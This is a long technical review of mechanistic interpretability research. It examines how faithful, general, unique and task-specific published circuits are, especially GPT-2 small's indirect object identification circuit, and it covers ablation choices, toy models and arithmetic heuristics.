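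To test the idea, they defined types of rule by eye and used an algorithm that matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to these types. Switching off all the neurons of one type did more damage on sums that fitted the rule than on other sums. Accuracy on the sums that fitted fell by an average of 29%, from a starting level of 95%, which makes sense if several other rules also support each answer. Switching off neurons from all the rules that applied to a sum did far more damage than switching off the same number from rules that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer from the rules that applied reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every training stage the researchers examined, so there was no sign of a separate, better algorithm.

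A clearly defined task, then, doesn't guarantee an equally clear mechanism. A researcher looking for a circuit that carries digits would have been looking for the wrong thing. The result may depend partly on how these models tokenize numbers, since Llama3-8B treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token rather than as separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model that tokenizes each digit separately might work differently.

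The study also shows that circuit methods can be used to study loose heuristics. But the resulting explanation is a catalogue of thousands of neurons rather than a three-step algorithm, and it is not much help in predicting mistakes. The sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected it to fail where too few rules applied. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was only slightly weaker on the failed sums.

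### A real model or a toy?

Researchers who are going to study a narrow task anyway could train a small model on that task alone, instead of studying a language model. The suggestion came up in the comments on a post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research about models with a single layer of attention heads. Elhage and colleagues had described such models as collections of "skip-trigrams", rules by which one earlier token and the current token together change the score of a possible next token. Shlegeris gave a counterexample with four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. If you know only one of the letters before Q, the letter after Q is equally likely to be T or F, so skip-trigrams can't predict it. A one-layer model with two heads can, because a head's attention shares add up to one. One head attends to B whenever B is present, which leaves almost no attention for C or D, so it helps predict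 the last letter only when the string starts with A. The other head does the reverse.

Shlegeris concluded that researchers shouldn't hope to understand a model without reference to the text it processes. Christopher Olah, who had worked on the original framework at Anthropic, agreed that researchers should use such text but worried about explanations that hold for only a narrow range of it. His main concern was whether models would be safe in situations unlike their training. He had once studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and soon found interesting patterns. When he went back to the full range of training text, his explanation no longer held, because the components also did other things, and often mainly did those.

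Another Redwood researcher asked Olah whether he doubted that studying a real model on a narrow task was better than training a toy model on the same task. Olah replied that he might prefer the toy because of superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has room to keep separate, so the same components take part in many unrelated computations. Most of those computations are inactive on a narrow set of prompts, so a researcher can easily miss them. A toy model has spare capacity, and a researcher can study it on everything it was trained to do. Olah acknowledged that this avoids superposition rather than solving it, and that a toy's circuits may not resemble those of a larger model, but he thought these limits were at least easy to see. The Redwood researcher mostly agreed, but thought narrow studies of real models were useful for explaining strange behaviour on a particular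 kind of input.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, later did almost exactly what they had discussed. The toy version of IOI has no grammar. The model sees two names, then one of them again, then a separator, and must produce the name that was not repeated. With one layer and one attention head, the model split its prediction evenly between the two names. With two heads it was always right. The first head's output was close to the sum of the vectors for the two names, and the second's was close to the right name minus the wrong one. Adding the two cancels the wrong name:

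(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

The real heads are messier, since the second also contributes some of the sum, but this explanation is still far simpler than one with 26 heads in seven classes. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be so complicated because those models must do many tasks at once.

But that complexity made the IOI study valuable. In a one-layer model, no head can read another head's output, so the toy model could not have contained heads that steer other heads or take over when they fail. The toy model is useful for showing how little machinery the task needs, but it would have been a poor guide to GPT-2. It was also trained on all 60 sequences that its six names allow, so its perfect score is not evidence that it could handle new ones.

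Findings from one toy model may not hold even for other toy models. Adhikari trained a second model, with one head in each of two layers, and it solved the task differently, by passing information from the first layer to the second. In *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods*, Wen (2023) found that ordinary training on nested brackets led small models to very different solutions, even under tight limits on the architecture, so inspecting individual heads could be misleading.

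The argument that real models contain complications that toy models lack still holds, but researchers who rely on it need to check their findings on ordinary text. The copy suppression study did this for one attention head and described it better as a result. Nikankin and colleagues' evidence comes from arithmetic prompts, so it doesn't show what else the same neurons do, which was Olah's worry. Olah still saw some value in case studies. He thought that most induction heads mainly do one thing, in which case overlapping circuits should interfere only mildly, and he described circuit research as a way to build "footholds and skills" until researchers can deal with superposition.

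### What a high percentage can hide

Another of Chan's reservations concerns how much of a model's ability an explanation covers, even when its score looks excellent. He gave a hypothetical example using loss, a standard measure of prediction error. Suppose that random guessing has a loss of 10, the full model has a loss of 2.1, and the part of the model that researchers have explained has a loss of 2.6. The share of the loss recovered is

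(10 − 2.6) / (10 − 2.1) = 7.4 / 7.9 ≈ 93.7%

A model a hundredth or a thousandth of the size might also have a loss of 2.6, so the explanation could account for 93.7% of the improvement over guessing without explaining anything the large model can do that the small one can't.

The percentage is high because guessing is a weak baseline. A loss of 10 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Even a crude model based only on word frequency does much better, so easy gains make up most of the 7.9 points. If the baseline were a small model with a loss of 3, the same explanation would recover (3 − 2.6) / (3 − 2.1), or 44%.

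Chan saw this as a problem for circuit research on real models in general. The usual faithfulness ratio is open to the same objection, because it compares the circuit with a model whose components have all been ablated. IOI is less vulnerable to it than most tasks because the logit difference gives no credit for merely expecting a name, which is an advantage of choosing a crisp task. But a good score on a task that GPT-2 small can do is weak evidence that the same approach would work on abilities that only much more capable models have. Comparing the circuit with a smaller intact model, as well as with an ablated one, would make it clearer how much of the difficult part a study had explained.

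### Problems that people can already solve

Stephen Casper criticized the choice of tasks more broadly in a 2023 series of essays on interpretability. He argued that the field needs tools for finding faults in high-stakes AI systems, yet it kept studying toy problems with trivial solutions. This gave researchers an unrealistic advantage, because they could easily guess the mechanism. People use neural networks for problems they can't solve by writing a program, and he expected that dangerous failures in advanced systems wouldn't come from trivial mechanisms either. He also complained that researchers didn't explain how they had chosen their tasks, so they might have tried many and reported only the ones that worked.

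Wang and colleagues explained their choice of task at length, so the complaint about disclosure doesn't fit the IOI study well. But their explanation supports his main point, since they chose the task largely because it would be easier to interpret.

Casper's argument is weaker when it infers that a mechanism is trivial because the task is. Anyone can say how to find the unrepeated name in a sentence, but nobody had predicted that GPT-2 small would do it partly by passing positions between heads, or that some of its heads would make the right answer less likely. In arithmetic, the obvious guess about the mechanism was wrong. Knowing how to solve a task gives researchers a hypothesis, and testing it can still surprise them. However, they lack evidence that they could explain a behaviour for which nobody can write down the right procedure.

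The usual defence of easy tasks, that a young field has to start with problems it can solve, was good in 2022 but is weaker now. Chan accepted it for the IOI study, and Casper also thought exploratory work should continue, though not as the bulk of the field's effort. Wang and colleagues wanted to find out whether interpretability of real language models was possible at all, and one success on a convenient task was useful evidence that it was. There have now been many such successes, so another study of a small model filling in a template adds little.

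Wang and colleagues' comparison of case studies to work on model organisms in biology has held up better, since types of attention head first described in one model have turned up in others. But most of the cases studied have been similar, with small models copying something from earlier in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues found much less overlap between circuits when the tasks were less alike, and the mechanism for arithmetic in larger models looked quite different. The comparison therefore supports further case studies mainly on tasks unlike those that researchers have already explained.

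## Does a published circuit hold beyond the prompts and metric it was built on?

The 87% figure for the IOI circuit comes from one score, one kind of ablation and fifteen sentence templates. If the 26 heads really are how GPT-2 small finds the unrepeated name, they should also do well when someone computes the score differently, ablates the rest of the model in another way or rewords the sentence. Researchers have since tried all three, and the results mostly support the findings about individual heads but not the claim that together they give a nearly complete explanation.

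### What an average leaves in place

The IOI study had trouble with ablation at first because the team's early averages came from IOI sentences, which preserved the information that a name was repeated. Suppose a Duplicate Token Head wrote 1 when it detected a repeated name and 0 when it didn't. Its average over IOI sentences would be 1, the same as its normal output on those sentences, so ablating it would change nothing and the head would appear to do nothing.

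Wang and colleagues instead used three-name sentences, which turn the 1 into a 0, but the average over these sentences still keeps whatever the two kinds of sentence have in common, such as the prediction that a name comes next. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, but not how it comes to predict a name. That limit is reasonable for a case study, but it comes from the researchers' choice of sentences as well as from the model.

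### Averages that hide mistakes

The study's faithfulness score compares the model's average logit difference with the circuit's. A circuit can match the average while being wrong about every sentence, as in this made-up example with two sentences:

| | Model | Circuit | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Sentence 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 |

The two averages are equal, so the circuit is perfect by the study's measure. But if we average the size of the gap on each sentence, the result is 3, nearly as large as the model's whole score. The study's measure can never give a larger gap than this per-sentence measure, because it lets overestimates cancel underestimates. One of the paper's peer reviewers raised this distinction, and the IOI circuit does much worse on the per-sentence measure.

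Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much the circuit's score varies between sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to about 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores can be this extreme because the formula divides by the model's own logit difference, which is sometimes close to zero. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

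We can treat the variation between sentences as noise if we only want to know how the model usually gets the answer right. To predict when it will fail, we have to account for that variation, because the failures are part of it.

### How much the ablation decides

Miller and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then varied the procedure on the IOI circuit:

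- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. When they also kept track of token positions, which best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed, the median was well above 100%.
- Using activations from a single three-name sentence instead of an average lowered the score, although for connections the drop wasn't statistically significant.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only at the positions the circuit specifies, lowered it.
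- Averaging over more three-name sentences raised it.
- Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging the percentages also raised it. In the two-sentence example above, this gives 40% and 250%, for an average of 145%, while dividing one average by the other gives 100%.

Some of these choices have a right answer. If a study describes a circuit as a set of connections, for instance, researchers should test it by ablating connections. Other choices change what the test measures. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny model whose weights were compiled from a program, so its workings are known. The model computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries nothing useful except the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with its value on another input therefore changes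 nothing, so by that test the connection isn't part of the circuit. But setting the value to zero removes the position information and breaks the model, which makes the connection essential. Both results are correct, and they differ only in whether knowing the positions is treated as part of the task.

A faithfulness score therefore means little without a description of the ablation. The choice of ablation also affects the circuit that researchers find, since they use similar interventions to decide which heads to keep. If the IOI team had seen a score of 150% or 40%, they might have kept adding or removing heads.

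### Causal scrubbing

Variengien, a lead author of the IOI study, later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, which makes every swap that an explanation permits, and got a much lower score. He ran the circuit on the correct sentence and fed everything outside the circuit a sentence from the same template with random names. In his first test, the MLPs could operate freely on every path in the circuit, as they had in the original study. The average logit difference was 1.85, about 50% of the model's. In a second test, he kept only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, and the logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22%.

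The results varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points in the first test. But he used 100 sentences, so the uncertainty in the average is only about 6 points, and chance can't explain the drop from 87% to 50%.

Variengien suggested two causes. Replacing activations with ones from a sentence with the wrong names does more damage than replacing them with an average. Causal scrubbing also restricts the paths that information can take, whereas the original test restricted only the heads. In the original test, a Name Mover at the end of the sentence could read the output of an induction head directly, a connection missing from the circuit diagram. Blocking these extra paths removed much of the performance, so the diagram leaves out paths that the model uses. He concluded that the circuit is probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing the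 behaviour, but that many other paths matter and are hard to describe briefly. He thought less of the explanation afterwards, but did not doubt the paper's main claims.

More recent measurements also depend heavily on the ablation. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the same 26 heads with three kinds of replacement value. Their scores subtract what the model achieves with an empty circuit, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others in this table:

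| Test of the 26-head circuit | Share of the model's score |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: averages over three-name sentences | 87% |
| Zhang and colleagues: averages over three-name sentences | 96% |
| Zhang and colleagues: constants chosen to match the model's output | 91% |
| Zhang and colleagues: activations from one three-name sentence | 64% |
| Variengien: causal scrubbing, MLPs unrestricted | 50% |
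| Variengien: causal scrubbing, direct interactions between heads only | 22% |

### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

A faithful explanation should reproduce a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name in fewer than 1% of IOI sentences, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model more than 99% of the time without reproducing any of its errors.

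The IOI circuit reproduces the model's correct answers much better than its errors. When Zhang and colleagues replaced activations outside the circuit with averages, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The circuit still did worse on errors than on correct answers about which the model had been equally undecided, so the gap isn't only due to errors being near ties that any small disturbance could flip.

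They then searched for heads that would make the circuit reproduce the model's missing mistakes. Adding 63 pairs of a head and a position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new sentences, and reduced agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reached at most 41.3%. The larger circuit matches the model much more accurately, but it is several times the size of the original, and nobody has explained most of the new parts.

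The added heads supply, among other things, information about the object being given, which the three-step algorithm doesn't use. In a sentence that ended "gave a bone to", the researchers replaced what these heads read from "bone" with what they would have read from "snack". Substitutions like this restored the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The object affects the S-Inhibition Heads, which then do less to steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name.

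uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, had already seen signs of this. They looked for the inputs on which three hand-built circuits differed most from the full model, using a million combinations of a test prompt and a second prompt that supplied the replacement activations. For IOI, many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and they suspected that heads outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Their prompts used only eight objects, so others might be worse.

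Their test was harsher than the original one. It compared probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not just the two names, and the second prompt could differ in object and place as well as names. Some of the failures may therefore come from information leaking in from the second prompt. Seven of the ten worst docstring cases shared the same second prompt, and the circuit tended to predict an argument called "file" that appeared only there. The greater-than circuit did well on the same test. Its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases, so a hand-built circuit can pass a worst-case test, at least on a narrow task about years.

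### Sentences that should defeat the algorithm

The three-step algorithm removes every name that occurs twice, so it should fail when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues used this to write trick examples that repeat both names by adding a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", just before John gives something away. The model preferred the wrong name in 23% of these examples, compared with 0.7% of ordinary IOI sentences. When the added sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the rate was only 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors.

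This counts in favour of the circuit, because the researchers used it to find a weakness in the model. But the model still ranked the right name above the wrong one 77% of the time on sentences where the algorithm gives no answer.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on similar sentences, in which the right name occurs two or three times before the final clause. They expected it to fail, but it did better than the model:

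| Mentions of the right name | Model's logit difference | Original circuit | Circuit ÷ model | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 |

This happens because the test keeps the output of the repetition-detecting heads only at the second "John", where the circuit diagram places them, and replaces it everywhere else with an average. The circuit therefore can't detect that "Mary" has also occurred twice. It detects only the repeated "John", which is always the right name to suppress, so the researchers built the answer into the circuit when they specified where each head acts. In the full model, S-Inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention roughly equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends mostly to "John". Nainani and colleagues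 call this "S2 Hacking", after the label for the second mention of the subject.

Nainani and colleagues then repeated the original path patching on the new sentences. They found that all 26 heads mattered again, and they found no important new ones. Adding ten connections that let the circuit register the second "Mary" lowered its score to 77% of the model's, and adding another ten for the third "Mary" raised it to 79%.

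The paper's conclusion that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well is true of the heads, which had the same functions on sentences that weren't used to find them. But the algorithm failed to predict what the model would do, and the original circuit's performance didn't match the model's. The new circuits don't fully explain how the model chooses between two repeated names either. Part of the explanation seems to be that head 2.2, a Previous Token Head, pays more attention to whichever name came first. The model's logit difference was about 2.8 when the right name came first and 1.2 when it came second.

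### One circuit for several mechanisms

The sentences used to build a circuit may not share a single mechanism, which is a more basic problem than whether the circuit explains new sentences. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether researchers would notice if they didn't.

They began by deliberately mixing two tasks that the model handles differently. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which a prompt lists which object is in which box and asks for the contents of one box. For each dataset, an algorithm selected the 5% of connections that mattered most in the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These were the faithfulness scores:

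| Circuit found on | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, so the tasks must depend on largely different mechanisms. Yet the mixed dataset produced a single circuit that combined the two, doing as well on addition as the addition circuit and better on entity binding than the entity-binding circuit. Of its connections, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect that it combined two largely different mechanisms.

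Nobody would mix addition and boxes by accident, but a single task may contain a less obvious mixture. To find out, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the word order, the number of people or boxes, or the kind of label. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, then tested it on 200 prompts from a related variant. A circuit failed to transfer if it did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models:

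| Task | Both circuits transferred | One transferred | Neither transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. The 86 one-way results are more difficult to interpret, because a harder variant's circuit may include everything the easier variant uses and so work on both. Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for sequence completion, the standard task for studying induction heads, transferred every time, so changing the prompts doesn't always change the mechanism.

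IOI did badly, with none of the seven pairs transferring both ways in GPT-2 small. One of the variants mentions Mary again before the final clause, much like the sentences on which Nainani and colleagues found that the model used all 26 original heads. The two results are compatible because the same heads can take part in different connections. That is good news for a researcher who wants to know which kinds of head exist, but not for one who wants a circuit diagram that still works on a slightly different sentence.

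### Two ways to find Mary

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate IOI circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over prompts. They did this by finding which earlier components caused each head to attend where it did. They then grouped the prompts by how similar their circuits were. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, according to whether the right name came first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by the wording of the template instead.

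Many of the signals passing between heads in GPT-2 small were the same in both groups, but Name Mover 9.9 received very different signals depending on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and 9.9 attends to the name with that mark. When the right name comes first, this can't work, and 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. These descriptions are tentative because a language model wrote and graded them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had descriptions that tested better than chance. The grouping doesn't depend on the descriptions.

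Wang and colleagues mixed the two orders in their dataset. They also did not investigate the Name Movers' keys, because they thought a name so early in the sentence was unlikely to carry much information about the task. Franco and colleagues' marks on "Kelly" are such information, and Zhang and colleagues found more when they studied the model's errors. Restoring the missing changes to the keys at the right name was enough to reproduce 35 of the 137 errors.

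### Is building circuits by hand the problem?

Defenders of case studies can fairly reply that much of this evidence comes from automated work. Rai and colleagues used only circuits that an algorithm had selected, and Franco and colleagues traced theirs automatically. Automated circuits also did badly at reproducing the model's mistakes. With averages as replacement values, three automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of GPT-2 small's IOI errors, compared with 15.2% for the hand-built circuit. The best of the three kept 6,498 connections, far more than anyone could explain by hand. Manual and automated studies share the weakness of defining a task first and then looking for one circuit that fits all of its prompts.

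Rai and colleagues propose estimating how much each connection matters on each prompt, grouping prompts with similar estimates, and then finding a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit had transferred, this method separated the two variants almost perfectly. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits also clearly specialized in different variants. For the other pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. The researchers also set the number of groups themselves, which they wouldn't know for a new task. For now, the method can help generate hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, but someone still has to check them.

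This reply only partly answers the criticism of hand-built studies. Wang and colleagues chose to leave out the keys and the MLPs, and later researchers found gaps caused by both choices. Manual work also makes the problem harder to fix. An algorithm can produce a circuit for each of 32 prompt variants, but a team that spends months on one circuit is unlikely to repeat the work for a variant such as the passive voice.

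In principle, someone who builds a circuit by hand has the advantage of being able to look closely at individual prompts, and this has often worked. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed the kisses and necklaces by reading the ten worst cases, and Nainani and colleagues discovered S2 Hacking by comparing where each head attended in the circuit and in the model. Wang and colleagues saw that the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary" in their trick sentences, but left this for later work. In all these cases, though, someone had chosen the prompts because the circuit might fail on them. Reading more sentences that a circuit already handles well is much less likely to reveal a second mechanism.

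A careful reader would also miss some differences. Name Mover 9.9 attends to the right name and copies it in both of Franco and colleagues' groups, so its attention pattern would look much the same in each. To find the difference, they had to separate the signals reaching the head, across many prompts at once. But splitting the scores by name order would have hinted at a problem much earlier. Miller and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that the IOI circuit was consistently more faithful when the right name came second. Researchers doing a hand-built study can make the same check with almost no extra work, by reporting scores separately for each template and word order and then reading the prompts where the circuit does worst.

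## Is a circuit the only one for its task, and does it belong to that task alone?

Researchers usually speak of "the" IOI circuit, which assumes that the circuit is both unique and specific to its task. Uniqueness means that no very different set of components would explain the behaviour equally well. Specificity means that these components serve this task in particular and aren't just parts the model needs for almost any text.

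A faithfulness test doesn't show that a circuit is the only one for its task, because another, untested circuit might also pass. All the prompts come from a single task, so the test also doesn't show whether the same components would matter just as much for arithmetic or exam questions.

### Two circuits with few edges in common

To test uniqueness, we have to decide when a circuit is good enough and how to measure the difference between two circuits. Let m(G) be the full model's accuracy on a task, and m(C) the accuracy of circuit C when everything else is ablated. The circuit is ε-faithful if

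m(C) ≥ m(G) − ε

where ε is the largest loss of accuracy we will accept. If the model scores 99% and ε is 2 percentage points, any circuit that scores at least 97% qualifies. The overlap between circuits A and B is the number of edges in both, divided by the number in at least one:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for faithful circuits that overlapped as little as possible. They used an algorithm that learns which edges to keep, favouring small, accurate circuits whose removal makes the model fail. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with an extra penalty for each edge reused from the first. They set every edge outside the circuit to zero, so each circuit had to work by itself.

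On IOI, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each less than 4% of the model's total. Both ranked the right name higher every time, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other tests, mostly of grammar, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%. When the researchers repeated the IOI search 20 times, only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them. Dropping the penalty and changing only the random starting point raised the number of common edges to just 20.

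Chen and colleagues argue that the model has several circuits for the task and that all of them are active in normal use. They distinguish these circuits from backup heads, which do little until other heads fail.

The paper's own figures cast doubt on whether the second IOI circuit is an independent way of doing the task. Removing the first circuit from the model reduced accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. If the second circuit were independent, the model should have kept using it. Either the edges the two circuits share matter far more than the others, or something else in the model prevents the second circuit from working.

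The shared edges seem to matter more than the others. The 11 edges common to all 20 circuits scored over 90% by themselves, while the full circuits averaged more than 900 edges. The overlap measure counts every edge equally, so it makes these circuits look more different than they are.

Chen and colleagues reduced the 11 edges to three, which still chose the right name 86.7% of the time. The three edges run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, the copy suppression head, and from that head to the output. In the full model, this head attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's score. In the three-edge circuit, its queries and keys receive no information about the sentence, so it probably attends equally to every position. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower John's score more. If so, a circuit can do a task alone by a method that the full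 model doesn't use.

None of the three edges is essential on its own, since removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The researchers also found good circuits with none of the three edges, but only after splitting the sentences by the order of the names. In each half, the right name is always in the same place, so a circuit could do well by always choosing, say, the first name, without noticing which name was repeated.

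Overlap also depends on what the circuit has to reproduce, and a stricter test leaves fewer alternatives. With another search method, the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 6.4% when the search scored circuits on the task alone, and 34% when circuits had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect alternative circuits. Suppose that each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's output. Ten edges can form 252 sets of five, so if there are only 200 distinguishable outputs, at least two sets must produce the same one. A real model has far more possible sets, and small differences in output don't change which answer scores highest. But the argument treats the model as roughly linear, and it shows only that two sets of edges will match each other. Chen and colleagues assume that those sets also match the full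 model. The argument makes non-uniqueness plausible, but the evidence for it in GPT-2 comes from the experiments.

### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

Researchers can check every possible circuit in a network with a handful of neurons, but not in GPT-2. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran each of its possible subnetworks by itself, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

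They then interpreted each of the 85 circuits by assigning logic gates, such as AND and OR, to its neurons in every way that fitted the neurons' activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations. Some of these are different algorithms. For example, a network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1, or by checking separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

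Starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't produce a unique explanation either. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced a step's value with its value on a different input, in both the algorithm and the network, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of placing them in the network. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one.

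This is a more serious problem for hand-built studies than a low edge overlap, because it concerns what the components do as well as which ones to include. But XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so few observations could rule out a wrong explanation. The number of explanations fell when a network was trained on several functions at once, up to about four functions. It rose steeply with network size, from a median of 38 circuit interpretations with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. A language model is much larger than these networks but also does far more with the same components, so we can't tell from these results how many explanations to expect.

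### Different edges, same mechanism

Different circuits can describe the same mechanism. Suppose a model has five heads that copy tokens in the same way, and any three are enough for a task. A search for a small circuit could return any of ten sets of three heads. All ten would describe the same mechanism, even though some of these sets have only one head in common.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of random words, as induction heads do. The researchers sorted the words into four bands by how common they were in the training data. In each model, an algorithm then found three circuits for each band and three for a mixture of all four, for a total of 75 circuits across the five models.

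In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 38.5%, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable, so someone who compared only the edges might have concluded that the model copies rare and common words differently. Three further tests pointed the other way:

- Some edges appeared in the circuits for only one band. Adding them to the edges common to all five conditions improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on their own, depending on the model.
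- The edges common to all five conditions did much worse than a full circuit. Adding those found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was unreliable.
- The researchers replaced the full model's activations at the final position with those from a prompt in another band. In all but the smallest model, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. Using a prompt from the same band made almost no difference.

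The edges shared by the circuits were also part of the mechanism described in earlier case studies. In the largest model, the core common to every condition included all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of induction heads.

These tests are informative only if they can detect more than one mechanism, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to answer in two ways, depending on the first token of the prompt. The models learned to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorized table after the other. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the table on MLPs. Circuits for the two methods overlapped by 21% on average, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same method. Edges found for only one method did not help with the other. So the tests can detect separate mechanisms, at least in a model built to have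 them.

According to the study, circuits might differ because the search is unstable, because several small circuits describe the same computation equally well, or because the model really has several independent routes to the answer. The evidence supports the first two explanations and leaves the third open. It comes mainly from copying, where there was little reason to expect more than one mechanism, with a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement. The work on IOI templates showed that different prompts for the same task can involve different mechanisms, and these tests are a better way to check for that than comparing lists of edges.

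### Does the circuit serve other tasks too?

If two tasks rely on the same components, we may learn little from a circuit for one of them about how the model does that task in particular. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured this overlap in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about colours, and easy and hard science exam questions.

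For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of components that mattered most according to EAP-IG, a fast estimate of the effect of patching. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared for at least half the prompts. They then calculated two scores. Reuse is the share of a single prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit, and it measures consistency. The specificity gap is

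(accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit) − (average accuracy lost by removing another task's circuit)

If removing the addition circuit cost 60 points on addition, and removing other tasks' circuits cost 58 on average, the gap would be 2 points. The researchers calculated both scores for whole components, meaning heads and MLPs, and again for individual neurons in the MLPs:

| Unit | Median reuse within a task | Average specificity gap |
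|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to their task, since removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but they changed so much from prompt to prompt that they hardly described the task as a whole. RelP, a second way of estimating importance, gave the same contrast, with gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros made little difference for heads and MLPs.

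The method also affected the circuits more than the task did. Circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 when EAP-IG found both. For a single task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an overlap of only 0.23. Someone comparing circuits from two papers could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference between tasks.

Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLPs. In the two Gemma models, MLPs made up more than 93% of the EAP-IG circuits. Only 26 of each model's 234 components are MLPs, so a circuit with 10% of the components includes most of the MLPs whatever the task. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 14 MLPs and three attention heads. One of these heads mainly attended to the start of the text, while the other two attended to whatever was relevant to the task.

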